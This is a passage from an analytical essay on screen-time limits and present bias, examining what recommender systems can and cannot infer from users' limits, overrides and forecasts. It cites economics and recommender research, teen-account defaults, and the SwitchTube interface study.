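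At breakfast, the effort of setting the limit now counts in full, at 0.2 units. Tonight's benefit counts for half, or 0.0625, so the effort outweighs it by 0.1375. Waiting until tomorrow looks better, because the effort then counts for only 0.1. The person also expects to set the limit tomorrow, because they believe their β will be 0.75. At that β, the effort would outweigh that evening's benefit by about 0.106, while putting it off another day would leave effort that counts for 0.15. But tomorrow their β is still 0.5, and they put it off again. They may never set the limit, even though by their own estimate the benefit of two evenings would outweigh the effort. With the other values unchanged, the same thing happens whenever the effort is between 0.125 and 0.375 units.

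A person like this would probably count as a non-user in Instagram's data but as a user in *Digital Addiction*. Present bias can therefore make people less likely to use limits, even when they know they have it.

Phone Dashboard closed an app when the time ran out, while Instagram's Take a Break only suggested stopping. Someone who expects to dismiss a reminder might still want a hard limit, which Instagram did not offer.

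Age could matter too, since the experiment excluded everyone under 18. Teenagers may be less aware of their overuse than adults, or less troubled by it. The Danish trial found that teenagers respond to tools that appear without their asking, so a limit could still affect them even though few choose to set one. To isolate the effect of age, researchers would have to offer teenagers and adults the same limit in the same way.

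Of these explanations, effort and encouragement have the best support. When Instagram turned the reminder on by default, nearly all of the younger teenagers had it, even though it was still a prompt they could dismiss. Low take-up under the old setting can therefore be explained without assuming that users strongly disliked the tool, that the tool was especially weak, or that teenagers differ from other users.

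Instagram made the choice for teenagers, so we still don't know how many would have chosen the reminder themselves. Instagram could find out by showing every teenager a screen with two equally prominent buttons, one to turn the reminder on and one to leave it off. I expect that between 2 and 89 percent would turn it on, but the existing figures don't narrow the range further.

### What keeping a default limit reveals

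When people leave a setting alone, we learn only that changing it did not seem worth the trouble. Teenagers who left Take a Break off in 2023 did not want it enough to find the setting, and those who have kept it on since 2024 do not dislike it enough to turn it off, which requires those under 16 to persuade a parent.

Together, the two rates suggest that few teenagers have shown a preference. If 1.8 percent turn the reminder on when it is off, and 3 percent turn it off when it is on, then about 95 percent leave the setting unchanged whether it starts on or off. This figure is rough because the 3 percent covers a whole set of protections and only users aged 13 to 15. The 95 percent may include some who would welcome a limit, some who find the reminder annoying and some who have never noticed it.

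For younger teenagers, keeping the default may reflect what their parents want. In an Ipsos survey commissioned by Meta, 94 percent of parents supported Teen Accounts. A 14-year-old whose parents refuse to turn off the protections counts towards the 97 percent who keep them, just like one who is glad to have them.

The hard limit in the settlement will make this problem worse in one respect. Until now, 16- and 17-year-olds could turn off the reminder themselves, so their choices were some evidence of what they wanted. Under the settlement, they too will need a parent's permission to lift the daily limit. But a reminder is much easier to ignore than a hard limit, so a teenager who regularly reaches the limit will have a stronger reason to ask a parent to lift it.

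Even then, a teenager may keep the limit because they can still use other apps. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. It has an interest in saying so because it wants TikTok and YouTube to accept the same rules. But participants in *Digital Addiction* also moved about half of the time they saved to other apps. Béjar expects that some teenagers will put their phones down after two hours and still crave more.

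Changing a default time limit is more informative than keeping it. Someone who lowers a two-hour limit to 45 minutes has made some effort to restrict their use, and the limit they chose is some evidence of how much time they want to spend.

Outsiders may struggle to see this evidence. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, but the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta has also agreed to share data with a new research foundation, but only from users who consent, and those users may differ from the rest.

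The settlement could still provide a useful test. If other platforms accept similar terms, the default limit will fall from two hours to one. If 95 percent of teenagers keep the two-hour limit and about 95 percent then keep the one-hour limit, they could hardly all think both limits were exactly right, so most would be accepting whatever limit the company set.

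## What a recommender can infer from a limit

A recommender can't observe whether a user is naive or sophisticated, but it can use a limit as evidence. The evidence is stronger when one kind of user sets limits much more often than another.

Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 400 have no self-control problem, 400 are naive and 200 are sophisticated. Suppose also that 5 percent of the first two groups set a limit, perhaps out of curiosity or to please a partner, and that 50 percent of the sophisticated users do.

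| | No self-control problem | Naive | Sophisticated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a limit | 20 | 20 | 100 | 140 |
| Set no limit | 380 | 380 | 100 | 860 |
| All users | 400 | 400 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 people with a limit, 100 are sophisticated, so a limit raises the probability of sophistication from 20 to 71 percent. The absence of a limit raises the probability of naivete only from 40 to 44 percent, because people without a self-control problem rarely set limits either.

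If the tool is so hard to find that only 5 percent of sophisticated users set a limit, the people with limits are 20 users without a problem, 20 naive users and 10 sophisticated ones. These are the same proportions as in the whole population, so a limit gives no information about which type a user is.

Low take-up alone would not stop a limit from signaling sophistication. If the hidden menu cut every group's rate to a tenth, only 14 people would set a limit, but 10 of them, or 71 percent, would still be sophisticated. The signal disappears only when sophisticated users are no more likely than others to set a limit, or when a default gives everyone the same limit.

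Setting a limit can even be evidence of naivete. In theory, sophisticated people decline a limit they expect to override, while partly naive people accept it. If we count partly naive people as naive and swap the two rates, so that 50 percent of naive users and 5 percent of sophisticated users set a limit, then observing a limit raises the probability that a user is naive from 40 to 87 percent.

Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, found a pattern of this kind among households in rural Odisha, India, that could buy insecticide-treated bed nets on credit. The nets need regular re-treatment, which households could decide on later or commit to by buying two re-treatments with the net. The researchers used purchases, stated beliefs about the future and survey measures of time preference to estimate that about a third of households were time-consistent,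 half were naive and a sixth were sophisticated. Naive households bought the commitment more often than sophisticated ones.

A platform therefore can't assume that the rates in the invented example apply to its own users. It would have to measure awareness separately in a sample of them and check which ones set limits. It may also miss the limits that matter most. *SwitchTube* reports that designers have built hundreds of self-control tools, including browser extensions that lock people out of a site. Sophisticated users have good reason to prefer these extensions to a message they can dismiss, and the platform may see only that the session ended.

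### Inferring preferences and biases together

Besides the limit itself, a recommender usually has a long record of the user's choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, developed a way to infer from such a record both what a person values and how they are biased.

In one simulated example, two people walk through a grid of streets to find a meal. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Beth, who is sophisticated, has similar preferences but reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut shop. Her detour works like a screen-time limit, since in both cases a person gives something up in advance to avoid a temptation.

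In the model, each restaurant brings some utility on arrival and some a step later. People divide the utility of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where a higher k means steeper discounting. This produces Alice's route if, for example, k is 1, a donut brings 10 units on arrival and −12 a step later, and the cafe brings nothing on arrival and 6 a step later. When the donut shop is three steps away and the cafe five, the donut is worth 10/4 − 12/5 = 0.1 and the cafe 6/7, or about 0.86, so Alice heads for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 10 − 12/2 = 4 and the cafe, still two steps away, is worth 6/4 = 1.5, so she goes in.

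People in the model can be naive or sophisticated, and they make mistakes. They choose an action with probability proportional to e^(αEU), where EU is the action's expected utility and a higher α means fewer mistakes.

To infer Alice's preferences and biases from her route, Evans and colleagues consider many combinations of utilities, beliefs about which restaurants are open, k, α and type of person. They multiply each combination's prior probability by the probability that such a person would take the observed route. Alice's route implies that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, because she set out for the cafe, but not by enough to resist the donut.

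In a longer example, a person eats at the donut shop twice and reaches the cafe once, by taking Beth's detour. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. Without time inconsistency, the model infers that they prefer donuts and can explain the detour only as a mistake. A recommender that learns only from people's most frequent choices would also wrongly infer that they prefer donuts.

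When 50 people judged the same three trips, 54 percent thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Even close agreement between the model and the judges would show only that the model matches human intuition, which could be wrong. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

Their other experiments show how much the history matters. When judges knew that the person was well informed and had gone to the cafe on two earlier trips, they rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. Without that background, other judges more often attributed the routes to false beliefs or a simple preference, and the model's results shifted in the same way. Alice might not have known about a closer donut shop, for example, and Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that was closed. A recommender whose only data is that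 someone set a limit also lacks this kind of background.

### What a history of limits can identify

Suppose a user sets a limit, reaches it, overrides it and sets it again the next morning. We can see what this reveals by replacing the numbers in the earlier evening example with letters. Let x hours on the app give ax − x²/2 units of pleasure at the time and cause cx units of tiredness the next day. At breakfast the user wants to stay for a − c hours. Without a limit, they expect to stay for a − β̂c hours but actually stay for a − βc hours.

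Two people with different degrees of present bias can leave identical records. In a hypothetical example, one person has an a of 4, a c of 2 and a β of 0.5. The other enjoys the app more but is also harmed more by it, with an a of 6, a c of 4 and a β of 0.75. Both want a 2-hour limit and stay for 3 hours without one, although the second person's bias is half as strong. The extra hour equals (1 − β)c, so a recommender can't use it to separate the bias from the harm.

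Overrides add some information about awareness. Suppose that dismissing the limit is a nuisance of 0.2 units, and that both people set the limit every morning and dismiss it every night. If they meant the limit to stop them, they must have wrongly believed that 0.2 would be enough, so each person's β̂ must be higher than their β. In the first case, β is below about 0.68 and β̂ is above it. In the second, the threshold is about 0.84. A recommender that lacks the value of c can infer that these people underestimate their bias, but not by how much.

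If they meant the limit only as a reminder, even that conclusion fails.

A forecast would help more than a limit. If someone wants to stay for 2 hours, forecasts 2.5 and stays for 3, they foresee half of the extra hour and therefore half of their bias, whatever the values of a and c.

To separate β from the cost of use, a researcher needs a known price. Suppose the researcher charges both people 1 unit per hour, payable the next day. At breakfast, both would cut their planned use from 2 hours to 1. In the evening, one cuts use from 3 hours to 2.5 and the other from 3 to 2.25. Each person's evening cut divided by their breakfast cut equals β, which is 0.5 for the first and 0.75 for the second. Strack and Taubinsky recommend this "pricing out," which works only if people value the later money equally on both occasions.

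| What the recommender observes | What it can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The limit set at breakfast | The hours the person wants | β, β̂ and the value of use |
| The limit, and use without it | The combined effect of bias and cost, (1 − β)c | β and c separately |
| The same limit set and overridden every day | β̂ is higher than β | Both values |
| The limit, use without it and a forecast | The share of the bias that the person foresees | β and β̂ separately |
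| Planned and actual responses to a known price | β | β̂, unless there is also a forecast |

These inferences assume that every evening is alike and that people make no mistakes in setting their limits. When circumstances vary, an observer can infer much less from behaviour. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, studied what an observer can learn from when people complete a task such as filing taxes. If the observer does not know how the costs and benefits of the task vary from day to day, the completion dates are compatible with any β, even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, a person has no present bias, but common assumptions about how costs vary produce estimates of β between 0.56 and 0.82. It helps to also know what people would pay to hand the task to someone else, but in another example the observer can learn almost nothing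 from 5 periods of such data and needs about 20 to estimate β closely.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that for any values of β and δ, some set of utilities explains a sophisticated person's choices exactly. Further assumptions can in principle identify both factors, but real data usually give a much better estimate of the product βδ than of either factor alone. Abbring and colleagues suggest that people's willingness to restrict their future choices may be more promising evidence, and they knew of no study that had formally used it in a dynamic discrete choice model.

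Strack and Taubinsky's reanalysis of the data on tedious tasks from *Working over Time* makes this look less promising. Even without the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates, the data fitted any average β from 0.66 (a strong present bias) to 1.12 (a bias towards the future). Knowing who chose to commit did not narrow this range much.

People's awareness of their own present bias is even harder to infer from their choices. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) assumes that people are sophisticated (they correctly predict their present bias) because their choices don't reveal β̂, the degree of present bias they expect to have later.

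Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a similar result for machine learning in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Even unlimited data on a person's behaviour, combined with the correct model of how they discount, is generally not enough to infer what they would choose under exponential discounting.

A person who stays for 3 hours may want 3 hours, or may want 2 but stay longer because of present bias. A 2-hour limit favours the second explanation if the person set it carefully. A recommender that only has to infer how long someone wants to stay can use the limit without estimating the present-bias parameter, β. It would need β to predict how the same person would respond to a different feed or a stricter limit.

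### The users who never set a limit

Suppose a platform shows less tempting videos to anyone who sets a limit. In the invented population, the change reaches 100 of the 200 sophisticated users but only 20 of the 400 naive ones. The other 380 naive users keep their original feed, although their bias may be just as strong. The selection problem is that the signal comes mainly from people who already know they overuse the app and misses most of those who don't know it.

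Users who have a self-control problem but set no limit also affect what the recommender learns. Suppose engineers remove everyone with a limit from the training data so that the system doesn't learn from their overuse. Of the 860 users who remain, 480 have a self-control problem, so the share with a problem falls only from 60 percent to 56 percent.

Users could in principle correct their feeds without a limit, by refusing tempting videos until the recommender stops offering them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this as a game between a recommender that maximises engagement and users who can decide whether to open an item but not how long they then stay. If a tempting item holds someone for 10 minutes on average and a more rewarding one for 4, the person must open fewer than 40 percent of the tempting items before the rewarding ones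 produce more viewing time. Users who refuse items give up some enjoyment now for a better feed later, so only those who look far enough ahead find it worthwhile, and the others end up with the feed that suits the recommender.

Shirali finds that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead users must look. But people who see no problem with their use have little reason to click.

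A platform could instead correct every feed, but 380 of the 860 users without a limit have no self-control problem, and the change might make the app worse for them. Another option is to learn which videos keep people with limits watching too long, and show fewer of them to similar users without limits. That works only if the same videos tempt both groups about equally. In Mahajan and colleagues' preferred estimates, β was 0.16 for sophisticated households and 0.06 for naive ones, so a correction based on the sophisticated households would have been too weak for the naive ones. The estimate for naive households is less certain, because without extra assumptions the method gives only a range for their time preferences.

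### Data that could reach naive users

Setting a limit suggests that a user is sophisticated, but forecasts can identify the naive users whom limits miss. In the simple evening example, only naive users stay longer than they forecast.

Real forecasts of screen time are noisy. Individual forecasts in *Digital Addiction* missed by about 35 minutes a day, although people underestimated their use by only 6 minutes on average. If the errors were independent, reducing one person's typical error to 6 minutes would take roughly 33 forecasts, or almost two years of three-week forecasts like those in the study. Forecasts are therefore better for estimating how common naivete is than for deciding whose feed to change, except for people whose forecasts are off by hours.

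A platform could also interrupt randomly chosen sessions with a short wait or a question about whether to continue. Random selection would include people who would never look for a limit. If a wait causes many more people to leave during one kind of video than during another, people may keep watching the first kind without much wanting to. The platform could then give less weight to minutes spent on such videos for all users. It would still need to check afterwards whether people were glad to have left.

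A recommender can also learn from ratings. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives each item two values for each user, enrichment (what the user gains from it) and temptation (its immediate appeal). Both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but the paper assumes that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices, because people think more carefully when they rate. An item that someone readily chooses but rates poorly is therefore probably tempting and not very enriching.

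Their recommender used this difference to outperform systems that ignored temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The method doesn't require users to set a limit or to know that they have a self-control problem. But it does need ratings, so people who rarely rate anything would be missing from the data, much as naive users are missing from data on limits.

Some signals require no effort from the user, such as signs that they are merely tolerating an item. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that relabelling a modest share of these signs improved retention and reduced wasted effort. They may identify videos that people sit through without interest, but are less likely to identify a video that someone enjoys at midnight and would have ruled out earlier in the day.

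### Other controls as training signals

Recent work has begun to build recommenders that use explicit instructions from users. *CLEAR* (2026) presents one that describes a user's interests in ordinary language and lets the user add or suppress them. If someone suppresses reality TV, that instruction overrides anything the system later infers from their behaviour. These instructions are about topics rather than time, but a recommender could store a time limit in the same way, so that one late night did not cancel it.

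Explicit signals can strongly affect existing feeds. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) trained TikTok accounts to receive cooking videos and then changed how the accounts responded. Cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for an account that kept watching such videos and 16 percent for one that stopped. When an account explicitly signalled disinterest, the share fell to about the level of a feed with no personalisation. In most of 15 further runs across three topics, signalling disinterest also reduced a topic's share more than not watching it did.

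Few people use such controls, however, and *CTRL-Rec* (2025) cites evidence that they often don't work. Developers also lack a good way to decide how much weight to give an instruction. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) reports that its team asked subscribers to rate their interest in 14 news topics, but found no research on news recommendation that used such declared interests as signals. It also notes that few of the standard accuracy tests, which developers run on past data, check whether a system follows users' requests. Few would check whether it respects a limit, either. A recommender that stopped offering videos at the limit would score worse at predicting the next click whenever the user would have overridden the limit.

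Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested whether people give more instructions when a system asks for them. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts lets people say what they want to see more of or avoid. It then simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's recommender towards those preferences, and adds and removes videos itself. In a ten-day study with 15 people, one version asked questions during browsing and another left users to act on their own. People refined their preferences 11.5 times on average with the questions and 0.14 times without them. Videos they wanted to see made up 49 percent of the feed with the questions and 20 percent without them.

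The study was small, and everyone in it had agreed to install a tool for changing their feed, so ordinary users might answer the questions less often. Still, the difference suggests that asking people could reduce the selection problem, because they would not need to recognise that they have a problem before giving an instruction. For time limits, the question should probably come in the morning, before the temptation begins.

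## Whether a recommender should treat a limit as the user's considered preference

Suppose a platform knows that a user wanted, at breakfast, to spend no more than 30 minutes on Shorts that day. At eleven that night, the user dismisses the limit and keeps watching. Better data can't resolve the conflict, because both instructions are clear and come from the same person. The platform has to decide whether the breakfast instruction carries more authority.

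### The case for the breakfast choice

Economists who work with present bias usually side with the preference the person had at breakfast. Laibson says it is common to treat present bias as an error and leave it out when judging a person's welfare. Laibson adds that present-biased people themselves agree with this standard for any trade-off that lies entirely in the future. In the example with 6 units of pleasure, 8 units of tiredness and a β of 0.5, the person at eleven disagrees with the limit only for tonight. They carry on, but if someone asked them at that moment about tomorrow night, they would want to stop at the limit, because β halves both amounts and 3 − 4 is below zero.

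The user also chose the limit when no video was on the screen, as an instruction about how the app should treat them later. In the lecture *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Schelling defines the conflict as one in which a person who could decide in advance, and rule out a change of mind, would decide differently from how they know they will decide when the time comes. This definition covers someone who sets a hard limit because they expect to want more, but not someone who sets a dismissible limit and sincerely expects to stop, since the second person foresees no later choice to guard against.

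If a platform ignores the limit and relies on engagement, it can harm users even when it is trying to please them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show this with a model in which q is the chance, after each item, that the user still wants more. Once they have had enough, they can leave only when an item fails to trigger an impulse to see the next one, and p is the chance that it does trigger one. If an item is worth v on average and the user's time is worth W elsewhere, then

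average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose q is 0.9, v is 1.5 and W is 1. With no impulsive viewing, the user watches 10 items and gains 5 units. If the platform finds more compulsive videos, raising p to 0.75, the user watches 13 items and gains only 2 units. If it instead finds videos that hold the user's real interest for 13 items, the user gains 6.5 units. The platform records a session of 13 items in both cases. Once p rises above about 0.83, the expected benefit is negative and the user quits, even though each earlier change had seemed to work because it lengthened sessions.

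In this model, the platform lacks information about how many items the user wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they want to spend and comparing their answers with the time they actually spend. A carefully chosen limit provides much the same information as those answers.

### Why the breakfast choice may not settle it

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a stricter test for judging welfare from choices. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Suppose again that the late session brings 6 units of pleasure and that β is 0.5. If the session causes less than 6 units of tiredness, the person approves of it both at breakfast and at night. If it causes more than 12, they reject it both times. Between 6 and 12, they reject it at breakfast but approve of it at night, so the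 test can't determine whether the session with 8 units of tiredness makes them better off.

One could argue that distance from the reward protects the breakfast choice from a lapse of self-control. Bernheim and Rangel point out that one could also argue that people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from afar. The pattern of choices is the same under both views.

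Bernheim and Rangel reject the argument that, by setting a limit, users settle which of their conflicting choices should count. Users set the limit before the evening, so they choose it in advance, just like the plan it is supposed to support. Asking them to confirm that the limit should count only adds another choice made in advance, and this could be repeated without end.

Bernheim and Rangel offer a way to recover the usual standard. If economists count only decisions that settle a whole plan at once, rather than in stages, the best plan is the one people prefer at the first moment. For a single evening, that is the plan they prefer at breakfast. By eleven that night, this plan still counts as optimal, but other plans for the rest of the night can also count as optimal.

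Bernheim and Rangel also accept evidence that a person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking the wrong way, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel argue that cues linked to a drug can make an addicted person mispredict how rewarding it will be, which is a reason to rely on choices made away from those cues. For a feed, researchers could ask people at night how much they expect to enjoy the next ten minutes, then ask afterward how much they did. If people regularly expect too much, their choice to keep watching deserves less weight. The same test could also give a reason to discount a limit set at breakfast, if people forget by morning how good the videos are.

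Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people always have a true preference to find. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, information and self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how that agent reasons.

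In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack for the following week. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. So even choices made a week ahead depended on the time of day when workers made them. Similarly, a user might set a 20-minute limit after a bad night's sleep and a 60-minute limit after a relaxed weekend. Both limits would be set in advance, and it isn't obvious which one is the user's considered preference.

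Even perfect reasoning might not settle what a person prefers. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then suppose that he has unlimited attention, information and self-control. He would know exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he might still have no way to weigh one against the other. Someone choosing between another half hour of videos and another half hour of sleep could be in the same position.

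Infante and colleagues are less sceptical of models with two conflicting systems when those models describe drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. By that reasoning, a platform has better grounds for treating a limit as the user's considered preference if the user has spent months renewing and breaking it than if they set it once.

Beck (2023) replies in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that economists can look for purified preferences without imagining an inner agent if they rely on structural rationality. Roughly, this means that a person's attitudes fit together. This answers the charge of bad psychology. But a user whose evening use conflicts with their limit could resolve the conflict either by keeping to the limit or by raising it.

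In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978), Schelling described people who try to control their own behavior as acting like two people in a contest for control. The "straight" one is usually in command, but the wayward one can ruin the plan by taking control only occasionally. An outsider asked for help has to decide which of them to obey, and this is harder than the names make it look. For example, a user who cuts their limit from 60 minutes to 30 and then to 5 may be gaining self-control or punishing themselves.

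A person who sets a limit at breakfast may also choose the wrong number. They may feel guilty after reading an article about screen time, pick a round figure at random, or misjudge how much free time they will have that evening. Infante and colleagues note that people tend to exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, and choosing a limit makes people think about screen time.

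A hard limit helps only if it is closer to the right amount than the person's unrestricted use would be. In the evening example, the right amount is 2 hours, and without a limit the person stays for 3 and loses 0.5 units. If guilt leads them to set a hard limit of 1 hour, they also lose 0.5, and with a limit of 30 minutes they lose 1.125. People can make a larger error than the one they are trying to correct, as they seem to have done with the gym contracts that left the average buyer worse off.

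### When an earlier instruction binds in psychiatry

In psychiatry, an earlier instruction can override a later refusal. Some people with bipolar disorder write a self-binding directive while they are well, asking clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they object. Legal systems differ in how much force they give these directives. Dutch mental health law recognises them, for example, but a court still has to authorise compulsory treatment.

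Suppose a woman's manic episodes begin with several nights without sleep and reckless spending. While she is well, she and her psychiatrist write down these signs, the medication she accepts and the longest hospital stay she would allow. She adds that she will probably say she feels wonderful and refuse treatment, but that she wants to be treated anyway. When the signs appear a year later, she refuses treatment.

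Whether an earlier directive should override a later choice depends on several conditions, most of which an ordinary screen-time limit does not meet.

| Condition | Self-binding directive | Ordinary screen-time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The person could decide competently at the start | A clinician confirms it | Nobody checks, though most adults could |
| They have since lost that ability | Clinicians judge that illness has impaired it | A tired or tempted user can normally still decide |
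| They asked others to disregard a later refusal | Yes, in writing | Not if they chose a limit with a button to continue |
| A specific event triggers the instruction | Named signs of illness | A number of minutes |
| Someone independent reviews the decision | A court or another clinician | Nobody, and the platform may profit from an override |
| Ignoring the instruction risks serious harm | Debt, injury or a lost job | Usually some lost time or sleep |

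The loss of competence matters most. Clinicians who follow the woman's directive have grounds to think that illness has distorted her later decision. A platform user's earlier and later decisions are usually both sound, so the platform can't justify a hard limit by claiming that the user is unfit to decide at eleven o'clock. Its justification has to be that the user asked to be held to the limit and understood what that meant.

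A user who chooses a dismissible limit has not asked for a hard one, so a platform that quietly made the limit hard would be enforcing an instruction the user never gave.

However, a phone limit may not need every safeguard in the table. Courts and clinicians are involved in forced treatment because it is a grave intrusion. Keeping an app closed until morning is a minor one, and the user can still read a book, phone a friend or open a different app. Clear consent, an expiry date and a way out in emergencies may be enough for an adult who wants a hard limit. Limits that a parent or a court settlement imposes on a teenager need a separate justification, because the teenager may never have agreed to them.

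### Enforcing a limit, not working against it, or changing the feed

A platform that takes a limit seriously can enforce it by closing the app, leave the app open but stop trying to draw the user past the limit, or change which items it recommends. These responses require different amounts of evidence about what the user wants.

Enforcing a limit needs the most consent because it removes an option the user is asking for at the time. It can also do the most damage if the limit is wrong. A platform has good grounds to enforce a limit if the user chose a hard limit, knew how to change it and has kept choosing it when calm.

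Not working against the limit needs much less. After the 30 minutes, the platform could stop sending prompts to return, turn off autoplay and stop counting further minutes as a success when it trains or tests its recommender. The user could still dismiss the limit and watch as long as they liked. The platform would only have to avoid steering the user towards the choice they had asked for help avoiding, without deciding whether their choice at breakfast or at eleven o'clock reveals their true preference.

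The platform can't avoid some influence, just as a cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the counter. Turning off autoplay is not neutral either, since it pushes people towards leaving. But if a user has no settled preference at eleven and would go along with whatever happens next, following the limit doesn't overrule them, and a user who does want to continue can do so with one tap.

The user might still lose something, such as a prompt about a live broadcast they would have been glad to see. A platform could reduce this loss by delivering messages from friends as usual and holding back only those it generates to increase use. The platform would also lose some viewing time, which may be the main obstacle in practice. Meta's rejection of a default reminder shows that companies weigh this kind of loss.

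A limit on minutes does not show how a user's recommendations should change. Suppose two people each set a 30-minute limit on the same app. One loves the woodworking videos in their feed but needs to sleep. The other thinks most of their feed is junk. A recommender that responded to both limits by removing the most-watched videos might help the second person, but it would take away the woodworking videos the first person values.

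Treating a limit as statistical evidence of self-control problems doesn't solve this, because the evidence is about the person and not the videos. A platform also shouldn't simply choose videos that bring use down to the limit. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, suppose more compulsive videos, with a p of 0.5, are also slightly better, worth 1.7 units each instead of 1.5. The user watches one video too many on average but gains 6 units instead of 5. Replacing those videos to close the gap between wanted and actual use would leave the user worse off.

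A limit provides a clue about what the user could be doing instead. Anwar and colleagues argue that the best recommendation depends on the alternatives outside the platform. In their model, people choose the option with the highest weighted average of enrichment (what they gain from it) and temptation. For example, a user might give enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation a weight of 0.6.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull on the user |
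|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Good comedy | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Scrolling in another app | 2 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Going to sleep | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |

Early in the evening, the alternative is another app. If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user leaves for the other app and gets 2 units of enrichment. If it recommends the comedy, they stay and get 5. At eleven, the alternative is sleep. The user goes to bed if the platform recommends the documentary, but the comedy keeps them awake and leaves them 4 units worse off. So the same video can be the best recommendation before the limit and harmful after it.

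Anwar and colleagues draw a similar contrast between someone who would otherwise be doomscrolling and a student avoiding exam preparation. For the student, the platform should recommend something barely tempting, or nothing at all. A limit may indicate when a user moves from one situation to the other, but it can't show which videos the user values, so the platform has to ask about content.

### Commitments that change the interface

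*SwitchTube* (2023) tested a tool that lets people change how an app presents videos instead of how long they can watch.

An initial survey covered 606 American YouTube users, recruited without any mention of cutting down. About 71 percent named at least one thing they wanted to change. Of the 817 goals they listed, 37 percent were to spend less time on YouTube and 5 percent were to spend more. Another 51 percent were about the kind of videos they watched, such as more educational ones or fewer meaningless ones. A time limit does not directly address most of these goals.

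The researchers then recruited 46 people from the survey who were already trying to change their use or planned to start within a month. Each person used three versions of a YouTube app, one week per version. The Explore version opened with an endless list of recommendations, played the next video automatically and added the word "viral" to every search. The Focus version opened with a search bar, hid recommendations unless the user asked for them and had no autoplay. The Switch version let people move between the two at any time.

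When people left the app, it sometimes asked them to rate the session from 1 to 7. The table shows the median participant's ratings and weekly use.

| | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes in the app | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Videos started | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |

People rated Focus above Explore on all three questions but spent more time in it. They started fewer videos and watched each one for longer, typically 10.6 minutes instead of 6.6. One participant said the time in Focus felt better spent even though there was more of it. A platform that aimed to reduce time spent would have ranked Focus last of the three versions.

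The advantage of Switch over Focus is less certain, because it was statistically clear only for satisfaction. Everyone also used Switch last, so familiarity with the app may have raised Switch's ratings. The comparison with Explore is somewhat unfair too, because the researchers deliberately made its search results worse. None of the versions had personalised recommendations, and these might have made Explore more enjoyable and harder to leave.

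The researchers call Switch an "adaptable commitment interface" and admit that the term sounds like a paradox. People could change modes without penalty, so Switch is not a commitment device in the usual sense. The median participant changed modes 8.5 times in the week. Some searched for a video in Focus, then turned on Explore to find related ones. The researchers think Switch helped because people could start without temptations on the screen. That may explain why people preferred both Switch and Focus to Explore, but not why Switch did slightly better than Focus, which also opened without recommendations and did not let people change to Explore. Participants did not rate being held to Focus for a week higher than being free to change.

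The SwitchTube study also did not record how much time participants spent on YouTube itself. They had previously spent about 87 minutes a day in YouTube's mobile app, far more than they spent in any version of SwitchTube. The results are therefore better evidence about which interface people like than about whether the interface changed their overall viewing.

For a recommender, a choice of mode has two advantages over a daily limit. It indicates what kind of content the user wants, since a person who opens Focus is looking for a particular thing. It also applies to the visit that is about to begin, so the user knows more about their situation than when setting a limit in advance. But the user is also closer to the temptation, and may choose Explore for the same reason that they would dismiss a limit.

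### Rules for changing a limit

Platforms can let users revise a limit under rules that make it harder to change on impulse. This is a middle option between a limit that users can override with one tap and one they can never override.

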